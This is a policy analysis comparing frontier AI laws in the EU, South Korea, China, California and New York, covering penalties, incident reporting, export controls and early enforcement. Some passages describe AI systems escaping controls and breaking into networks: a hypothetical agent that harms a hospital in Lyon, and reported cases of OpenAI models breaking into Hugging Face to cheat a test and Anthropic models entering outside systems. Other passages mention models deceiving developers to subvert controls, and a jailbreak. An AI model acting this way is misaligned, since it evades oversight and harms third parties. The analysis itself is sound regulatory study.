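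| EU AI Act: AI systems | Market access, or effects through output used in the EU | Depends on use, not computing power | Required for non-EU providers of high-risk systems | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, for banned practices | In stages, February 2025 to August 2028 |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Effects on the Korean market or users | 10^26 operations and other criteria, for safety duties | Required above certain business sizes | 30 million won | January 2026 |
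| China: generative AI measures | Market access: services to the public in mainland China | None | None | Blocking of foreign services; penalties under other laws | August 2023 |
| California: SB 53 | Training a frontier model, probably with a Californian connection | 10^26 operations; most duties above $500 million revenue | None | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York: RAISE Act | Territory or market access: a model developed, deployed or operating partly in New York | 10^26 operations; $500 million revenue | None, but developers must register | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |

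For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum penalty is $600 million for breaching the EU's model rules, $1 million per violation in California, and about $20,000 in South Korea. The Korean fine is too small to make a large company change a model, so the law depends on developers wanting to keep good relations with the ministry or avoid publicity.

Even when a law applies to a foreign developer, a fine may be hard to collect. American courts generally refuse to enforce other countries' fines and penalties, so the European Commission can count only on assets it can reach in Europe or in a country willing to help. Those are enough against the large American developers, but a company that publishes a model for free download from outside the EU may have no offices or paying customers in the EU. Against such a company, the Commission can only restrict the model's availability,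 which works poorly because withdrawing a model does not retrieve the copies people have already downloaded. South Korea would face the same difficulty.

China enforces its rules against foreign AI services almost entirely by blocking them, which it has the technical means to do. California can easily collect penalties from companies based there, but SB 53 gives the attorney general no power to take a model off the market. If a Chinese developer with no American assets ignored the law, California could win a judgment but would have no practical way to collect it, and Californians could go on using the model.

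## The texts of AI laws: where duties agree, differ or contradict

A developer that falls under several of these laws can usually obey them all at once. The EU, California, New York and South Korea all require developers of very large models to look for serious risks and manage them, and much of that work overlaps. The laws differ more on which incidents a company must report, to whom, and how quickly. These differences are a nuisance, but they don't force anyone to break the law. True conflicts are rarer, and most of the plausible ones involve export controls, consumer protection or secrecy rules.

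### Safety frameworks and risk assessment

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that, according to National Law Review, must describe how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators, protect unreleased models from theft and govern internal use of those models. Companies can largely decide what to promise, but California can penalise them for breaking those promises. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies have much of the relevant expertise, so the state trusts them to design the safeguards and gives public bodies ways to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar requirements, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks that extends to bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

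In Europe, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice fills in the details for companies that sign it. They too write a framework, which must state in advance how much risk they would accept. When they release a model, they give the AI Office a report explaining why it meets that standard. (Following the Code does not legally prove compliance. Schwab and colleagues point out that only official harmonised standards create that presumption, and none exists yet for general-purpose models.)

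The Code requires every signatory to assess four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. SB 53 covers roughly the first three but not manipulation. Under SB 53, as Fine explains, a risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The European definition of systemic risk has no numerical threshold and includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.

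South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers above its threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and to submit the results to the science ministry. Schwab and colleagues found that the act refers to broader concerns such as critical infrastructure, public health and financial stability, but names no catastrophic danger such as biological weapons.

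One set of tests could serve all four governments. A developer that measures how much its model helps a novice make a pathogen can use the result in its Californian and New York frameworks, its report to the EU's AI Office and its Korean submission. It would have to edit the material for each reader, because the American states want a public document and the AI Office gets a fuller version than the public does. *Compliance in a Global AI Market* (Freshfields, 2025) also found that the European and Californian rules overlap on transparency, governance and incident reporting, although neither replicates the other.

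The governments differ more in what they can do with these documents. California can check whether a company followed its own plan, while the European Commission can decide that the plan is inadequate and request changes to the model. If the two disagree about the same risk assessment, the developer has to satisfy the Commission, and can do so without breaking California law.

California also gets some information that other governments may not. Large developers must send its Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Whether the AI Act covers models used only internally is disputed, so California could learn about a dangerous unreleased model well before the EU does.

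### Twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer

In a study completed in August 2026, Schwab and colleagues examined AI laws and policies from the EU and nineteen national jurisdictions, excluding the United States and China. None of those covered hosts a frontier developer by their definition. Between 8 June and 30 July, they searched the original legal texts and kept 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills that deal with general-purpose AI or the risks specific to it. They recorded what each one contained on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting and detecting dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. If a full search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction.

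Sixteen covered at least three of the four areas, but only 22 per cent of the provisions were binding, a pattern the researchers call convergence on form and divergence on force. The pattern is clearest in evaluation. Of the 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI, six were binding and 90 let organisations assess themselves. Eleven jurisdictions had a body that evaluates models, but only the EU's AI Office had the power to act on its findings.

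The study concludes that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers, but one passage counts Article 30 of South Korea's law as such a duty. The conclusion is more accurate, because Article 30 mainly supports voluntary certification and provides that companies should try to obtain it for high-impact systems.

The texts covered incident reporting even less. Only 27 provisions required or recommended it, and 19 of those stated no consequence for failing to report. Ten jurisdictions had no reporting duty of their own, though EU law covers two of them, France and Germany. Outside the EU, no model provider in the sample had a binding duty to report a serious AI incident.

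These counts measure how much governments have written, so a long guidance document can produce more records than one strict article. The researchers built their categories partly from the AI Act, so the EU was certain to score well. They also left out national security and defence, where some of the sharpest conflicts are likely to arise.

Still, the lack of binding law limits how many conflicts are possible, because a developer can lawfully ignore a recommendation. Governments that address the same danger in different words also often make compatible demands. On loss of control, New South Wales asks its agencies about limits on self-replication and an emergency off switch, Indian guidelines call for human approval of critical actions, and the European Code tells signatories not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable. A cautious developer could do all three. Bills in Brazil, Chile, Kenya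 and Nigeria would impose binding duties on developers, but none had passed by the end of July.

### One incident, several reports

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a large Californian developer discovers that one of its AI agents has escaped its controls and broken into a hospital network in Lyon. Doctors lost access to patient records over the weekend, and a patient died as a result. The developer has stopped the agent, so nobody is in further danger. The developer has signed the European Code and sells the model in all four places. The model exceeds every computing threshold.

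| Law | Who must be told | Deadline | What the report must contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 16 March (15 days) | The date, a short plain description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use |
| New York: RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 4 March (72 hours) | Much the same as in California |
| EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay under the Act; between 3 and 11 March under the Code | The harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the company's response, and an analysis of the cause |
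| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Nobody | None | Nothing |

The incident qualifies in California because a loss of control caused a death, and the definition does not say where the death must occur. New York uses the same definition, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have covered only incidents linked to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. If the agent were still endangering patients, California's SB 53 would also require the developer to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Appropriate authorities include any police or public safety agency with jurisdiction, according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack, so the French police could qualify.

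The European deadline depends on how the company classifies the harm. The Code allows ten days for a death, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. A careful lawyer would assume the shortest plausible deadline and file by 3 March. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

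South Korea requires large developers to have a system for responding to safety incidents, but its AI law creates no channel for reporting individual incidents. The nearest equivalent Schwab and colleagues found was a set of voluntary guidelines under which financial companies should report incidents immediately to the authority that supervises them. In summer 2026, the Korean government was consulting on a notice for developers of very large models that may fill part of this gap. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, could require separate reports in any of these jurisdictions.

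The developer can meet every deadline. It might send New York a brief notice on Thursday, when it still knows little, and give the EU a detailed account of the cause months later. Keeping these accounts consistent is harder. The developer could accurately describe the event as a "loss of control" in one report and a "cybersecurity breach" in another, but a plaintiff's lawyer could use the difference against it.

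If the patient survives unharmed, the American duties may not apply at all. They may also not have applied to the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, when OpenAI's models carried out more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED. In August a senior official at California's Office of Emergency Services told a hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. LawAI examined the laws of California, New York and Illinois and thought it "far from clear" whether any of them required a report.

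The doubt comes mainly from one clause in SB 53. A developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert the developer's controls, even if nobody is hurt, but only if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. METR notes that the clause excludes behaviour in tests designed to elicit deception. OpenAI's models were taking a test of hacking ability, so that exclusion probably didn't apply, but someone would still have had to show that the models deceived OpenAI and that the catastrophic risk had risen. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company asked for a tougher version of the law, which it had once opposed.

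Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, looked for this kind of gap more systematically by writing eight criteria for when an AI incident needs an international response. They applied the criteria to ten incidents, including a China-linked spying campaign that used Anthropic's Claude and the mass creation of sexual deepfakes with the chatbot Grok. Under the criteria, five incidents warranted escalation, two an alert and three no international response. This exercise tested the researchers' own criteria rather than the laws, so their conclusions about SB 53 and the AI Act rest on their reading of those laws. Other readers might also classify some of the incidents differently.

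Critics' main complaint is that the New York and California laws usually require confirmed harm before a developer must report an incident. A developer may detect the theft of its model but never learn who was hurt, because the harm happens outside its systems. Public health rules avoid this problem by requiring governments to notify the World Health Organization of any case of smallpox. The European Code partly addresses it by requiring signatories to report the theft of a model within five days, but New York and California still require a death or bodily injury before a theft must be reported.

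Gomez and colleagues also found no rule for adding up smaller incidents. If criminals used the same flaw in a model for 40 frauds of $30 million each, the total would be $1.2 billion, but no single fraud would come near California's $1 billion threshold. The AI Act mentions harm that spreads "at scale" but has no method for counting it. EU rules already require banks to combine computer failures that have the same cause, and lawmakers could copy that approach.

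### Export controls and foreign inspectors

American export controls came closest to creating a true conflict in June 2026. Anthropic had recently launched Fable 5, a widely available model with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

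Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting past Fable's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration and found only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it, and switched off both models for all customers that day, including Americans.

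The directive applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic suspended access for everyone, presumably because it had no quick and reliable way to tell its users' nationalities. An American rule for foreigners therefore spread to all users overnight, much as the Brussels Effect would predict, although it spread a prohibition and not a safety standard. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they now need nationality checks.

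The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that approved American government organisations and participants in Anthropic's security programme regained access to Mythos first, and that Fable returned the next day with extra filters.

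Europe was trying to get access to Mythos at the time. Anthropic had offered it to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reports that the two were working out how to make access secure. On 1 July the Commission said the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA was testing the model by September, more than three months after the agreement in principle. The American ban had lasted 18 days, so it can explain only part of the wait.

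Anthropic therefore did not face a true conflict that June. No European law obliged it to keep selling the models, and ENISA was relying on an invitation. The Commission could not compel access to models until 2 August. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards, also works by agreement and has no legal power to demand access.

The same directive could create a conflict today. If the Commission used Article 92 to demand access to a model for its own experts, and the US government barred all foreigners from access, the developer would have to disobey one of them. A European version would not help, because the Commission would want to test the model itself. Withdrawing the model from Europe would remove much of the reason for a test, but the Commission might still fine the company for refusing.

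The AI Act may offer a way around this, because it lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. METR, an American organisation that tests frontier models, already has a contract to advise the AI Office on methods for assessing loss of control. American citizens could test the model in the United States without breaking a ban based on nationality. But sending their detailed findings to Brussels might count as exporting controlled technology, and the Commission might not want to depend on people who need the US government's permission to tell it what they found.

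The American government could solve the problem more simply by licensing access for foreign inspectors, much as Chinese officials ended the conflict over audit papers by giving permission. A commentator for IAPP objected that the June order sorted people by nationality instead of threat, so it locked out French and British cyber-defenders while ignoring American criminals. Licensing allied testers would answer that criticism, and Washington could still revoke the licences.

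### The Federal Trade Commission's warning

In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote to more than a dozen technology companies, including Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Ferguson warned the companies that they might violate this ban if they censored Americans, or weakened the security of Americans' data, to satisfy a foreign government. He named the EU's Digital Services Act and two British laws, the Online Safety Act and the Investigatory Powers Act. He noted that companies might be tempted to apply one policy everywhere because it is simpler.

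That temptation drives the Brussels Effect, so the warning could matter even if the FTC never sues anyone. But the warning does not by itself create a true conflict for companies, because the FTC was concerned with how they treat Americans, while the European rules on online content protect people in the EU. A company can obey both by running its service differently in each place.

A foreign order that applies worldwide would remove that option. In early 2025 the British government reportedly ordered Apple to provide access to users' encrypted backups anywhere in the world. If Apple had complied while promising Americans that nobody else could read their backups, it would have had a serious problem with the FTC. Apple instead withdrew its strongest form of encryption from Britain.

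Ferguson did not mention the AI Act, and his argument fits most safety rules badly. To show that a practice is unfair, the FTC has to prove that it causes substantial injury which consumers cannot reasonably avoid and which the practice's benefits do not outweigh. That would be hard to prove about a model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent. Ferguson's argument fits the Code's rules on manipulation better. If a developer trained its model to refuse certain requests for political persuasion to comply with the Code, and Americans got the same refusals, the FTC might call this foreign censorship.

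The developer could reply that it wanted the safeguard anyway, or it could apply a separate filter only in Europe. The separate filter would fail if the developer published the model for free download, because everyone who downloaded the model would get the refusals trained into it. Europe does not require a developer to give Americans those refusals, but a developer with only one version may have no practical way to avoid doing so.

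### Truthful outputs and bias

The American government has a related objection to laws against bias. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. In it, he objected that a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination might force models to produce false results, and he directed the FTC to explain when state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs" conflict with the federal ban on deception. The order concerned state laws, but the same argument would apply to a European duty.

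The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps against those biases. Suppose a company sells software that scores job applicants from 0 to 100. The software was trained on past hiring decisions, and it gives women an average score of 58 and equally qualified men 66. To sell the software in Europe, the company corrects the scores. An American official might object that the company has altered the model's "truthful" output.

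It is hard to say what the truth would be here. The original scores accurately predict whom employers used to hire, but not who would do the job well, so correcting them may make them a more accurate measure of ability. A company could also avoid most deception charges by telling customers about the correction, because the FTC has to show that a practice is likely to mislead them.

The AI Act's own bias duties cannot create a true conflict yet, because they start in December 2027 at the earliest. Once they apply, a company could sell software corrected for bias in Europe and the original version in America. The original might still violate American civil rights law, which also forbids discrimination in hiring.

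Another order, from July 2025, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. This condition applies only to sales to the federal government, so a developer could meet it with a separate version for those sales or avoid it by not bidding.

### Chinese content rules

China regulates what a model may write much more directly. Its rules for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or damages national unity. Under a technical standard, companies should test for compliance with banks of questions. The model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata.

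Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) contrasts this control of content in advance with the EU's focus on risk, and argues that companies cannot follow the Chinese, European and American approaches without major extra cost. It gives no figures for that cost, and its argument is better evidence that the rules are fragmented than that they contradict each other. It also warns that compliance in China depends heavily on how officials interpret the rules, so it is hard for a company to know what it has to build.

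A company can avoid a true conflict by offering a separate service in China, because the measures apply only to services offered to the public there. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so they don't need one. When a Chinese developer such as Alibaba or DeepSeek publishes a model for download, it may keep some of the refusals it learned for the Chinese market. The measures don't require those refusals abroad, so an American or European law against them would force the developer to retrain the model but not to violate the measures.

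Labelling rules are even easier to satisfy together. Like China, the EU requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a form that machines can detect, and a single file can carry both marks.

### Secrecy and disclosure

Some laws require companies to disclose information that other laws require them to keep secret. SB 53 and the European Code both include exceptions for such conflicts. Under SB 53, a company can remove trade secrets from what it publishes, along with material whose release would harm cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Signatories to the European Code are expected to give the AI Office complete reports on their models, but they can make redactions that national security law requires. An American developer with classified test results could therefore leave them out of its report without breaking the Code.

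That exception does not cover everything the Commission might demand. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it require documents after an incident, and these might include users' conversations with a model. The US Stored Communications Act forbids some online services to disclose the contents of users' messages, and normally makes no exception for a foreign government's demand. Whether the US law covers conversations with a chatbot is arguable. If it does, an order for the full text could create a true conflict, which the company might avoid by getting users' consent or by offering the Commission statistics instead.

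In May 2025 an American judge hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its duties under privacy law, including the GDPR, which gives people a right to have their data erased. The GDPR makes an exception for data needed in legal claims, so the duties may not have truly conflicted. The judge ended the ongoing duty to keep new conversations that autumn. Although this was a copyright dispute, a regulator investigating an AI safety incident could make a similar demand.

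Chinese developers have the clearest potential conflict. China's Data Security Law forbids anyone to give data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without official permission. If the EU's AI Office ordered a company in Hangzhou to hand over its safety tests, and Chinese officials withheld permission, the company could not obey both the order and Chinese law. The Commission sent its first formal demands for information about general-purpose models to OpenAI and Anthropic, so the problem is still hypothetical for Chinese developers. The threat of delisting from US stock exchanges ended China's resistance to US inspections of audit papers, but Chinese developers that publish their models for free have much less to lose in Europe.

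## Conduct so far: regulators and developers under the new laws

So far regulators have used these laws mainly to ask questions. The European Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, and South Korea has put off issuing fines. Developers have had longer to react because their European duties began a year before enforcement did. Some have changed what they publish or sell.

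It is often hard to tell whether a law caused a change in a developer's conduct, because the largest developers were already testing models for dangerous abilities, and publishing their plans for doing so, before any law required it. The best evidence is a company's own statement that it acted because of a law, or a product that differs between countries. Even then, the company may have changed only its documents, not the model.

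### Four months of European enforcement

The AI Office spent a year talking to developers before it had the power to compel them. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, these "technical compliance dialogues" remain the Office's preferred method, though it may use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, also describes the supervision before August as very cooperative.

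On 24 August the Office sent its first formal demands, each headed "Simple request for information". Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties to evaluate those models and reduce the risks. The letters went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, 2026). The Commission confirmed the number on 1 September but did not name the companies. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said most of the questions concerned safety and copyright (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

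The letters followed a summer in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test and Anthropic's got into the systems of three outside organisations. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face break-in under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A Californian official later said the incident fell below her state's reporting threshold. The European rules seem to have given a regulator information that OpenAI's home state did not require, although the company had good reason to be open about a break-in that was already public.

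On 11 September Regnier told reporters that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public over particular incidents. The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU. This matters because a recall can only remove a model that a company has put on the European market, and the model most involved in the Hugging Face break-in was for internal use only.

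In October the AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic again. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny that relays a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation, and how the companies monitor the use of their models. By late November the Commission had asked for more information. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

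If those answers ever become public, they could be the best evidence yet of how European supervision affects developers' conduct. But supervision may not be the reason for any repairs they describe, because a company whose model has just escaped from a test environment will want to repair that environment whether or not European regulators write to it.

At the start of December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The public record up to 6 December contains no finding, fine or restriction under the Act's rules on general-purpose models. If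 the investigations open, the Commission may argue that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research, and the companies can reply that the Act exempts research.

Four months is a short time by the Commission's standards. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, it opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later. But frontier developers replace their models every few months, so a decision that took as long would concern models that customers had long stopped using.

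Staffing is a more serious limit. According to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. A few days before enforcement began, Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) put the unit's staff at 36. On either count, the Office has little more than one safety specialist for each company it questioned in August. It can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford, and has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

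A unit of about forty people can read thirty sets of answers but cannot repeat the tests behind them. Campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell complained about this in an open letter in November. As Uuk summarises it, they argued that the most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the means to check claims about computing power and test results. European enforcement has so far produced correspondence, but nobody has shown publicly that it has made a model safer.

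### South Korea and California

South Korea has deliberately done less. Its grace period of at least a year means no company can expect a fine under the AI Basic Act before late January 2027. The science ministry opened a help desk for companies when the law took effect and has spent much of the year on detailed rules. A developer could have ignored the safety duties throughout 2026 without being fined, so the absence of penalties is not evidence of whether developers complied.

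California's SB 53 is home-state law for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but it is a useful comparison. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the statute by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated as highly capable at cyberattacks. The group said that, at that rating, OpenAI's own safety framework required protections against the model acting contrary to its operators' wishes, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that these protections were necessary only if the model could also work by itself for long periods, and that its framework had been unclear on this point.

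That argument shows a weakness in any law that holds companies to their own promises, because a developer that makes vague promises is harder to catch breaking them and may make vaguer ones next time. Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly summaries of the incidents that developers report.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

In August 2025, the Commission published the first signatories of its Code for general-purpose models. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Mistral in France, Aleph Alpha in Germany and Cohere in Canada, but no Chinese developers. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and complained that other parts of the Code, especially on copyright, would hurt innovation. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty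 and went far beyond the Act.

By the summer of 2026, the Commission could say that most relevant developers had signed the Code and were implementing it. Signing is voluntary, but companies that refuse must still comply with the law. Mätzler writes that the AI Office expects non-signatories to meet the requirements of the Code's three chapters in some other way. Slaughter and May adds that companies feel pressure to sign, both from the Office and because their competitors have signed, but do not know how much protection signing will give them.

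The safety chapter largely commits its signatories to things they had already promised, so their signatures are weak evidence of a European success. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, promised to publish frameworks for managing the most serious risks of their models. Anthropic had published its first in 2023. xAI's earlier promise may explain why it accepted this chapter although it disliked much of the Code.

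Meta offers a rough comparison with the companies that signed the Code. It published a safety framework in February 2025, five months before it rejected the Code, so it was doing at least some of the same work as the signatories. Outsiders mostly can't see what else signatories do, because it goes into their reports to the AI Office. If the Office has persuaded a developer to run another test or delay a release, the evidence is probably in those reports or in meeting minutes. The Code may therefore have changed more than outsiders can tell, but the companies' earlier promises mean this can't be safely assumed.

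### One safety framework or several?

The main safety frameworks apply globally. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework base safeguards on a model's capabilities, and neither sets a higher standard for customers in Paris than for customers in Chicago. This is convergence of a sort, but the law did not start it, because the companies wrote the first versions before European or Californian law required them.

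In September 2025, two months after the European Code made harmful manipulation a required subject, Google DeepMind added it to its safety framework. The timing suggests European influence, but the company attributed the addition to its own years of research. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and left the subject to its usage policies. When it later signed the Code, it did not have to restore persuasion to the framework, because it could assess manipulation in its reports to the AI Office instead.

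In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a compliance framework for California that covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. It kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary statement of what it thinks developers should do, including where the law requires less. This matches Christoph's expectation that companies will divide paperwork by jurisdiction when that is cheap, but it does not show that they divide their safeguards, since results from the same tests can go into both documents.

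California can penalise a company for breaking the promises in its SB 53 framework, so careful lawyers will want that framework to promise as little as the statute allows. The law can therefore leave a company's more ambitious commitments in a separate document that nobody can enforce.

### Changes to the product itself

Text watermarking is the clearest case of a European rule changing how a model behaves everywhere. Since August 2026, the AI Act has required AI-generated content to be marked. This is fairly easy for pictures, but plain text has no hidden layer to hold a mark, so the usual solution is to alter word choices very slightly.

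A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from several plausible candidates. Suppose a secret key labels half of the candidates as favoured at each step, and the model chooses those slightly more often. In 1,000 tokens of human writing, about 500 will be favoured by chance, give or take 16 or so. If a detector with the key counts 600, the text almost certainly came from the model. In 200 tokens, human writing would contain about 100 favoured tokens, give or take 7, and the model's writing would contain about 120. A few human texts in every thousand would score that high, which helps to explain why the Commission exempted texts of 200 tokens or fewer.

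Slaughter and May reports that Anthropic introduced a watermark of this general type in its models worldwide and explicitly linked it to the AI Act. Many users were angry. Some objected that the watermark slightly changes the text itself, and others feared that it would label their own lightly edited writing as machine-generated. Anthropic says readers cannot perceive the difference.

Slaughter and May wonders whether the worldwide rollout had more to do with saving computing power, since running a separate model for each region is very expensive. It would still be a Brussels Effect, because the high cost of separate versions drives that effect. The test is whether Anthropic would have watermarked its text without the Act, and its explanation suggests it would not have. Google was already marking text from its Gemini chatbot in 2024, so the same duty probably changed Google's practice less.

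American customers who dislike the watermark have little legal recourse. In *The Brussels Effect and the Limits of Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Gmeiner (2026) points out that the constitutional guarantee of free speech restrains the government, whereas a company that applies a European rule to Americans does so by choice. Watermarking helps people recognise machine-written text, but it does not address the dangers that worry safety regulators most, such as a model escaping its controls.

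In January 2026, after users had produced huge numbers of sexualised pictures of real people with xAI's chatbot Grok, X announced both worldwide and local restrictions. Grok would no longer edit photographs to put real people in revealing clothing, wherever the user was, but it would be blocked from generating similar pictures from scratch only in countries where they were illegal. Journalists could still get Grok to make such images weeks later, so the announcement overstated the change.

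No single law explains why the developer introduced the filter. Britain's regulator had opened an investigation, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked the chatbot, and the publicity was terrible. Later that month the Commission opened a formal case under digital legislation other than the AI Act, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes. The AI Act's ban on systems that make such images without consent did not apply until 2 December. The episode shows that a developer can apply a filter country by country within days when it wants to, which counts against any general claim that AI safeguards can't vary by country.

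### What Europeans got late

European customers have waited longer than Americans for several AI products. The companies' reasons varied, and the best-known cases had little to do with safety law.

| Product | What happened in the EU | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Arrived in July 2023, about four months after the United States | The Irish privacy regulator wanted more information |
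| Meta's Llama models that handle images | Licences from 2024 withheld permission from people and companies based in the EU | "Unpredictable" European regulation, chiefly over training on personal data |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Arrived in spring 2025, about five months after the United States | The Digital Markets Act, a competition law |
| OpenAI's age prediction for ChatGPT | Began later than the general rollout of January 2026 | "Regional requirements" |

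None of these companies blamed the AI Act's safety duties. The problems with Bard, Llama and Apple Intelligence all arose before those duties began in August 2025. The delayed age-prediction system was itself a safeguard. It estimates whether a user is under 18 and applies stricter settings if so. OpenAI did not specify which requirements it meant, but privacy law is a likely candidate because the system infers age from how people use the service. European rules may have left teenagers in Europe less protected than those in the United States for a few weeks.

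Companies also have reasons to exaggerate a law's role in a delay. Apple was fighting the Digital Markets Act while it held back its features, and customers annoyed about missing features can help a company oppose a regulation. Delays can also come from translation, testing or a shortage of servers. If a company later releases the same product unchanged, the law probably delayed it without improving safety, but the law had more effect if the company changed its data practices before the release.

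Slaughter and May reasonably expects the AI Act to cause delays of its own, but it does not report a case in which this has happened. The most prominent model that most Europeans could not get in 2026 was Anthropic's Mythos, and the company's own limits on access and the American order of June are enough to explain why.

### How Chinese developers have responded

Chinese developers have responded to foreign demands in very different ways, and DeepSeek alone has given two opposite answers. In January 2025 Italy's privacy authority asked the company what personal data its chatbot collected. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. The order could not stop people from downloading the model itself.

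South Korea's privacy regulator got more cooperation from DeepSeek a few weeks later. The company appointed a Korean representative, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law, and suspended new downloads of its app. By the time the app returned in April, DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy, let users keep their prompts out of its training data, and stopped sending prompts to a cloud company in Beijing. DeepSeek later became more cooperative in Italy too. In January 2026 the Italian competition authority closed a case after the company committed to warning users more clearly that its answers might be false.

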